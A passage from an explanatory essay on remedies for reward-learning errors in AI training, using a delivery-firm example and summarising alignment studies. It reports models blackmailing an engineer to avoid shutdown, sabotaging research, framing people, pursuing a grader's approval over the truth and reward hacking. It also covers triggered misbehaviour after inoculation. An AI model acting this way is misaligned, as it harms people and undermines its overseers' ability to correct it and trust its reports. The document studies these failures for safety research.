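A reader who repeated the experiment found that the correction had not changed what the program recognised. Its response to the bar growing without a rescue barely moved, from 0.578 to 0.597, and its response to a rescue with the bar frozen stayed near 0. The reader's explanation was that the bar grows with every rescue in the recorded games, so the program can unlearn a bad strategy from examples of play but cannot learn to tell the rescue from the bar. It could learn this from altered images. As few as 40 pictures of a rescue with a frozen bar, labelled as rewarded, raised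 its response to such rescues, and its response to the bar alone fell from 0.516 to 0.191.

### Breaking the reward chain on purpose

The altered images worked because someone could separate the rescue from the bar and knew which one counted. The delivery firm can do the same for early departure by adding night-train parcels. Separating the facts from the grader's own judgement is harder, because the recorded mark normally depends on the dispatcher's judgement of what the owners want. The firm has to know the right answer in a case where the dispatcher is fooled, and base the reward on that answer instead of the dispatcher's judgement.

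A closed bridge can meet all of these conditions. Suppose the city warns the owners on Monday that a bridge will close on Tuesday. The owners don't tell the dispatcher, but they leave the closure in the traffic feed that the assistant reads. The dispatcher marks the bridge plan good and the detour bad, and the owners reverse both marks before they are used for training. The assistant that pursues punctual parcels scores 1, and the one that pursues the dispatcher's belief scores 0.

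If 10 of 1,000 tasks are like this, pursuing the dispatcher's belief still earns 990 good marks, a shortfall of only 0.01. A firm that tolerates a shortfall of 0.05 would need more than 50 such tasks to rule out that goal, or an adversary that repeats the 10 until the shortfall exceeds that limit. Minimax regret is useful here because the reward is now correct in the cases where the goals differ.

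Two weaknesses remain. The assistant might learn to recognise the staged closures, for instance because they always fall on a Tuesday, and follow the dispatcher's belief on other days. And because the owners' belief now determines the reward, the assistant might learn to follow that belief instead of the dispatcher's.

Other cases cannot be staged. Suppose some parcels go to an office tower where a mailroom signs for them. The assistant has worked out from the pattern of complaints and repeat orders that the mailroom holds afternoon parcels until the next day. Nobody at the firm knows this, and the receipts all show punctual deliveries. The owners can't reverse the wrong marks because they don't know which ones are wrong.

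The mailroom's habit is what Friedl and colleagues call a latent fact. Better instruments can help by making such facts observable. The paper's example is Neptune, which astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A tracker inside each parcel would similarly make the mailroom's habit observable. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe everything they want to ask about. Even with perfect instruments, a system could still pursue the recorded number itself.

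### Crediting the grader's beliefs

When no case can distinguish two goals, something else in training must favor the right one. The theorem that rules out a guarantee of honesty applies to training that does not favor any agent over an equally capable one. A remedy can therefore try to make training favor the honest agent, or change what agents learn from the feedback.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting each judgement in light of what the person believed. They start from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judged it from video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers knew that the judge believed the ball was in the hand, they could conclude that the judge values grasping and reward that instead of placing the hand in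 front of the ball.

In the paper's model, people value situations by their features. Let λ be the list of features a plan really has, ε the list the grader believes it has, and R the list of what each feature is worth to the grader. Then

true value = λ · R and feedback = ε · R.

Developers who know ε can work out R from the feedback and then calculate the true value. Suppose the dispatcher now gives points instead of "good" or "bad", and cares about two features: being on time and being short.

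| Plan | Dispatcher believes | Points given | Actual features | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road, ordinary day | On time, long | 10 | On time, long | 10 |
| Across the closed bridge | On time, short | 12 | Late, short | 2 |
| Detour around the bridge | Late, long | 0 | On time, long | 10 |

The ring-road plan shows that punctuality is worth 10 points. The bridge plan got 12, so shortness is worth 2. The detour's true value is therefore 10 and the bridge plan's is only 2, although the dispatcher gave the bridge plan 12 points and the detour 0.

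The calculation works only if the dispatcher's beliefs vary enough. If the dispatcher thought that every short plan was on time and every long one late, the points would determine only the combined value of the two features, which is 12. The bridge plan's true value could then be 2, 10 or anything else. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when no such ambiguity remains, and they prove that this holds if linear combinations of the beliefs cover every combination of features that can occur.

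It also requires the developers to know which features the grader thinks in, what the grader believed about each plan, and which features the plan really had. The last is the mailroom problem again. Lang and Forré accept that exact knowledge is unrealistic and show that a richer model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can. They suggest building it from a large pretrained model, whose internal features might translate into human ones. The work is theoretical, with no experiments. The method addresses the referent errors that a grader's mistaken beliefs encourage, and would do little about early departure, because the dispatcher saw it clearly.

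### Selecting on what is inside the model

If training runs with different random seeds can end with different goals, developers could train several models, inspect their internals and keep one with the right goal. This could prevent either error, since a model that represents parcels arriving on time as its goal differs internally from one that represents departure times or the dispatcher's approval, even if they all behave the same.

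Suppose each run has a 10 percent chance of producing the intended goal. Twenty runs would then include at least one success about 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^20). But the internal check would have to be very accurate. If it approves every model with the intended goal and 10 percent of the others, it will approve on average 2 good models and 1.8 bad ones, so only slightly more than half of the approved models would have the intended goal. If all runs produce the same goal, there is nothing to select from. Twenty runs of a large model would also be extremely expensive.

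Developers could instead include the internal measurement in the reward, so that one run is enough. Friedl and colleagues mention this kind of interpretability feedback as future work on honesty. But a model could then learn to satisfy the measurement without having the right goal. If developers keep the measurement out of training, it remains useful as a check but can't influence the goal.

Neither version appears to have been tested as a remedy for these errors, but the need for internal checks is growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning reveals less. Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including ways to monitor misaligned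 thinking that a model does not write out.

### Teaching the reasons

A demonstration shows a model what to do but doesn't specify why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested whether supplying the reason improves behaviour in new situations. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of conversations and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

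| Further training | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

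The first dataset contained thousands of examples of the right action in very similar situations but helped only a little. The advice dataset worked far better with a tenth of the text, although the AI in it never faces a dilemma or takes action. Most of its effect came from one step, in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19 percent.

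Training directly on similar dilemmas lowered the score on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, so the test stopped being a good indicator of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best on those audits.

In another set of experiments, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs that behave well. Blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. Varying those tasks by adding descriptions of software tools that the model never needed made its behaviour on the dilemmas improve faster.

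Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. When it had to use tools, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. This resembles a proxy error, because chat had always accompanied the good behaviour the model learned. The delivery firm could try to prevent a similar error by training the assistant on discussions of why customers need their parcels on time and what a planner should do when the dispatcher has missed something.

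The experiments did not test for referent errors. An assistant that pursues approval could learn to write thoughtful explanations because graders like them. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. A contrastive-belief test before and after training with these methods could show whether the training reduces the grader's influence.

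### Asking for the bad behaviour

When the reward itself favours a mistake, developers can request that mistake in the training prompt, then leave the request out when the model is in use. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) calls this *inoculation*.

In ten of the 1,000 tasks, the dispatcher approves a plan that crosses a closed bridge. An assistant that does what the owners ask earns only 990 good marks, because the owners want parcels delivered on time. If the owners add "For this exercise, submit the plan that the dispatcher will like best" to the prompt, then sending vans to the bridge becomes what they asked for, and this assistant earns all 1,000. The reward no longer favours pursuing approval over obedience, but it doesn't favour obedience either.

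Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation by fine-tuning small language models on flawed examples. In one experiment, on a proxy error, they trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They chose training reviews so that those mentioning ambience always scored 3 or 4 and the rest always scored 2 or less, then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. Training with a prompt that instructed the model to give higher scores to reviews mentioning ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data. Prompts that named a different feature, such as shoe size, worked much worse.

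Another experiment is closer to a referent error. Researchers trained Gemma 2B on arithmetic problems for which the user had already proposed an answer. The user's answer was always correct, and the model learned to praise it before working through the problem. The model could have learned to agree only when the answer was correct, or to agree with any answer a user proposed. Most prompts that told the model during training that the user was correct made it less likely to endorse wrong answers later, though they usually slightly reduced accuracy on the task itself. This is not exactly a referent error, because the user's belief did not determine which responses the researchers trained on.

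The method is sensitive to wording. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Developers can screen prompts by checking how strongly each one brings out the bad behaviour before training. The correlation between that measure and the prompt's later success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. The screening failed in the fifth, a coding task with the base version of Qwen 2, because none of the prompts brought out any cheating before training.

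Anthropic has applied inoculation to reinforcement learning on production tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that it substantially reduced *emergent misalignment*, in which a model learns one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as cheating on code, and then starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes that work and examines what misalignment remains after inoculation.

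### How far the training carries

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models looked well behaved on standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on obviously false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for false answers. The model then gave no misaligned answers to unrelated questions unless a system prompt was designed to trigger them. With the original training prompt, it gave misaligned answers 21.6 percent of the time if another model had written the false trivia answers and 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Reinforcement learning is more like the second case, since models learn from their own output. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

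Even a prompt with the opposite meaning can trigger the behaviour. The researchers trained models on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models almost never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without the instruction did so 31 percent of the time. With the instruction, the inoculated models gave that name close to 100 percent of the time, and they also gave it at a substantial rate when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan and colleagues, reports a similar effect in models inoculated against insecure code. Telling them that they write *secure* code brought back some of the misbehaviour.

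Adding good data has the same limitation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time in ordinary tests, but 22.3 percent of the time when a prompt asked it to format its answer as Python code. Likewise, a delivery firm that used inoculation might have an assistant that aims for on-time delivery until an email mentions what the dispatcher would like.

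These results fit the judgement of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why*, published by the same company seven months earlier, is more encouraging but also contains evidence for this view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar dilemmas, but in situations very different from those dilemmas it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first production model to receive the newer methods. Models trained on the constitution still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model has not fully taken on the character it has learned about.

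So the better methods carry over to some new situations, but we can't tell much from one good test result about how far they will carry over. The uncertainty is greater for referent errors, because none of the training on reasons or framing included a case where a grader was wrong, the developers knew it, and the model had to choose between the grader and the truth.

### Which remedy suits which error

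In the table, "tested" means someone ran an experiment on that kind of error or something close to it. "Inferred" means the entry follows from theory or from the definitions of the two errors.

| Remedy | Proxy error | Referent error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-regret training | Tested: works in mazes, even with very rare distinguishing levels if regret estimates are good | Inferred: no help alone, and harmful if the reward follows the grader's mistakes |
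| Several hypotheses and a human choice | Tested: more coins in CoinRun, though far from all | Inferred: helps if the person knows the facts that the grader missed |
| Staged breaks in the reward chain | Inferred: unnecessary, since an ordinary distinguishing case is enough | Inferred: removes the grader's belief as a candidate, but not the final reward |
| Modelling the grader's beliefs | Inferred: little effect | Inferred: works in theory if the beliefs and the facts are known |
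| Selection on internal structure | Inferred: needs varied runs and a very accurate check | Inferred: the same |
| Explanations and principles | Tested on a similar failure: large improvement in new situations | Inferred: uncertain, since a model can give good reasons to win approval |
| Inoculation | Tested: recovers most of the lost accuracy on restaurant reviews | Tested on a similar failure: less agreement with mistaken users, but sensitive to wording |
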